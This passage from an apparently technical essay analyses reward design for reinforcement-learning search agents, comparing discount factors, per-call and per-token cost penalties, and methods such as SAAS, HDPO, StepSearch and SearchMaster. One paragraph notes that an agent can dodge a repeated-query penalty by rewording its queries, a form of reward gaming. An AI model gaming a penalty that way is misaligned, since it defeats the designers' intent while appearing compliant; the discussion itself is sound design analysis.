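Suppose a model can guess correctly 10% of the time, or research the question for 50 steps and succeed 80% of the time. At $\gamma = 0.95$, the expected discounted reward is 0.8 × 0.077 ≈ 0.06 for research and 0.10 for guessing, so the model should guess. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the reward for research rises to 0.48, so the model should research. Moonshot AI's post shows that a developer used this incentive on long tasks, but it doesn't show how much the incentive helped, because it doesn't report the value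 of $\gamma$ or compare the results with training without the discount.

*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* is related theoretical work on reasoning without search, and it treats the discount as a small penalty per token. It analyzes Blackwell optimality, which requires a strategy to remain the best for every discount factor close enough to 1. Under that standard, length only decides between equally accurate strategies. A search agent's designer would have to find out how close to 1 the discount factor must be for tasks of 50 or 100 steps.

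### Charges that suit the length of the task

One remedy is to compare a rollout only with other successful rollouts on the same question. SAAS does this by penalizing calls beyond the fewest used in any correct rollout. A question that always takes 40 calls then incurs no penalty. But the number of calls varies more on long tasks. If one rollout finds the page by luck after 15 calls and another needs 40, the second is penalized for 25 extra calls and earns −0.25, less than a wrong answer.

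HDPO's separate efficiency signal avoids this because it normalizes the differences before applying a fixed weight. Four correct rollouts with 40, 50, 50 and 60 calls would get efficiency advantages of +0.23, −0.02, −0.02 and −0.19, almost the same as the +0.24, −0.03, −0.03 and −0.17 for one, two, two and three calls. The signal needs at least two correct rollouts. If a model succeeds 10% of the time and makes eight attempts at each question, it gets two or more correct on only 19% of questions, so training would rarely teach it to make fewer calls on the hardest tasks.

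Designers could also charge for money spent. If a search costs a cent, a charge of 0.05 implies that a correct answer is worth 20 cents. For a research report worth $50, the same search should cost 0.0002, and 100 searches would cost 0.02. Liu and colleagues define a cost that suits this purpose:

$$C = c_{\text{token}} + \sum_i c_i P_i$$

Here $c_{\text{token}}$ is the cost of the model's tokens, $c_i$ is the number of calls to tool $i$ and $P_i$ is the price of one call. At the paper's price of $0.001 per call, the 101 calls that BATS made per question cost about 10 cents of its $1.10. Tokens made up the rest, so a charge per call would miss most of the expense. The agents could also load up to 150,000 characters from one web page, far more than a list of search results contains. A charge on tokens would reflect that difference, but it might also push the agent to rely on search snippets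 instead of opening pages.

StepSearch penalizes repeated passages, so it doesn't penalize a long chain of new, useful searches, but the total penalty can still grow too large. If one passage in three is a repeat in each of 60 searches, the penalties total 20, while the reward for new information can't exceed 1. A designer would have to average the penalty over the rollout or cap it. Penalizing only identical queries is milder, but the agent can avoid the penalty by rewording them. Neither version would stop an agent that looks for a nonexistent source with a new query each time.

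Of the remedies, bounding the total penalty has the most relevant experiment. *SearchMaster* (Tan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) trained 9B and 27B models on rollouts of up to 200 tool calls. Its penalty on the ratio of page openings to searches never exceeds 0.5, so it does not grow with the length of the rollout. A correct answer earns at least 0.5 and a wrong one at most 0, so the penalty can't make a wrong answer more rewarding than a correct one.

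Average accuracy on six sets of long search questions rose from 38.2% to 51.5% for the 9B model and from 51.3% to 62.5% for the 27B model. These gains come from the whole method, in which the model also writes its own training questions. Tan and colleagues discard questions that a copy of the model can answer without tools. The reward for writing a question rises with the fewest distinct searches used in any successful attempt, up to ten. The training questions therefore require long searches, which may contribute more to the gains than the penalty does.

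Many agents trained with a search penalty tend to search about once per question. OTC-PO, IKEA, SAAS and AutoSearch all trained their agents on short questions, and their published tests don't include tasks that need dozens of searches. Lowering the penalty for long tasks would not undo this habit unless the model also trained on long tasks.

The existing evidence applies even less to report-writing. A report has no short reference answer, so a correctness gate can't be applied, and the designer needs a graded score from a judge. Suppose ten more searches raise that score from 0.70 to 0.75. Each search adds 0.005 on average, a tenth of a 0.05 penalty per search, so the model would stop although the report was still improving. Anthropic's post describes evaluating reports with a judge that scores factual accuracy, completeness and whether the agent used its tools a reasonable number of times.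 Neither Anthropic nor Moonshot AI reports an experiment that compares report quality with and without a search penalty.
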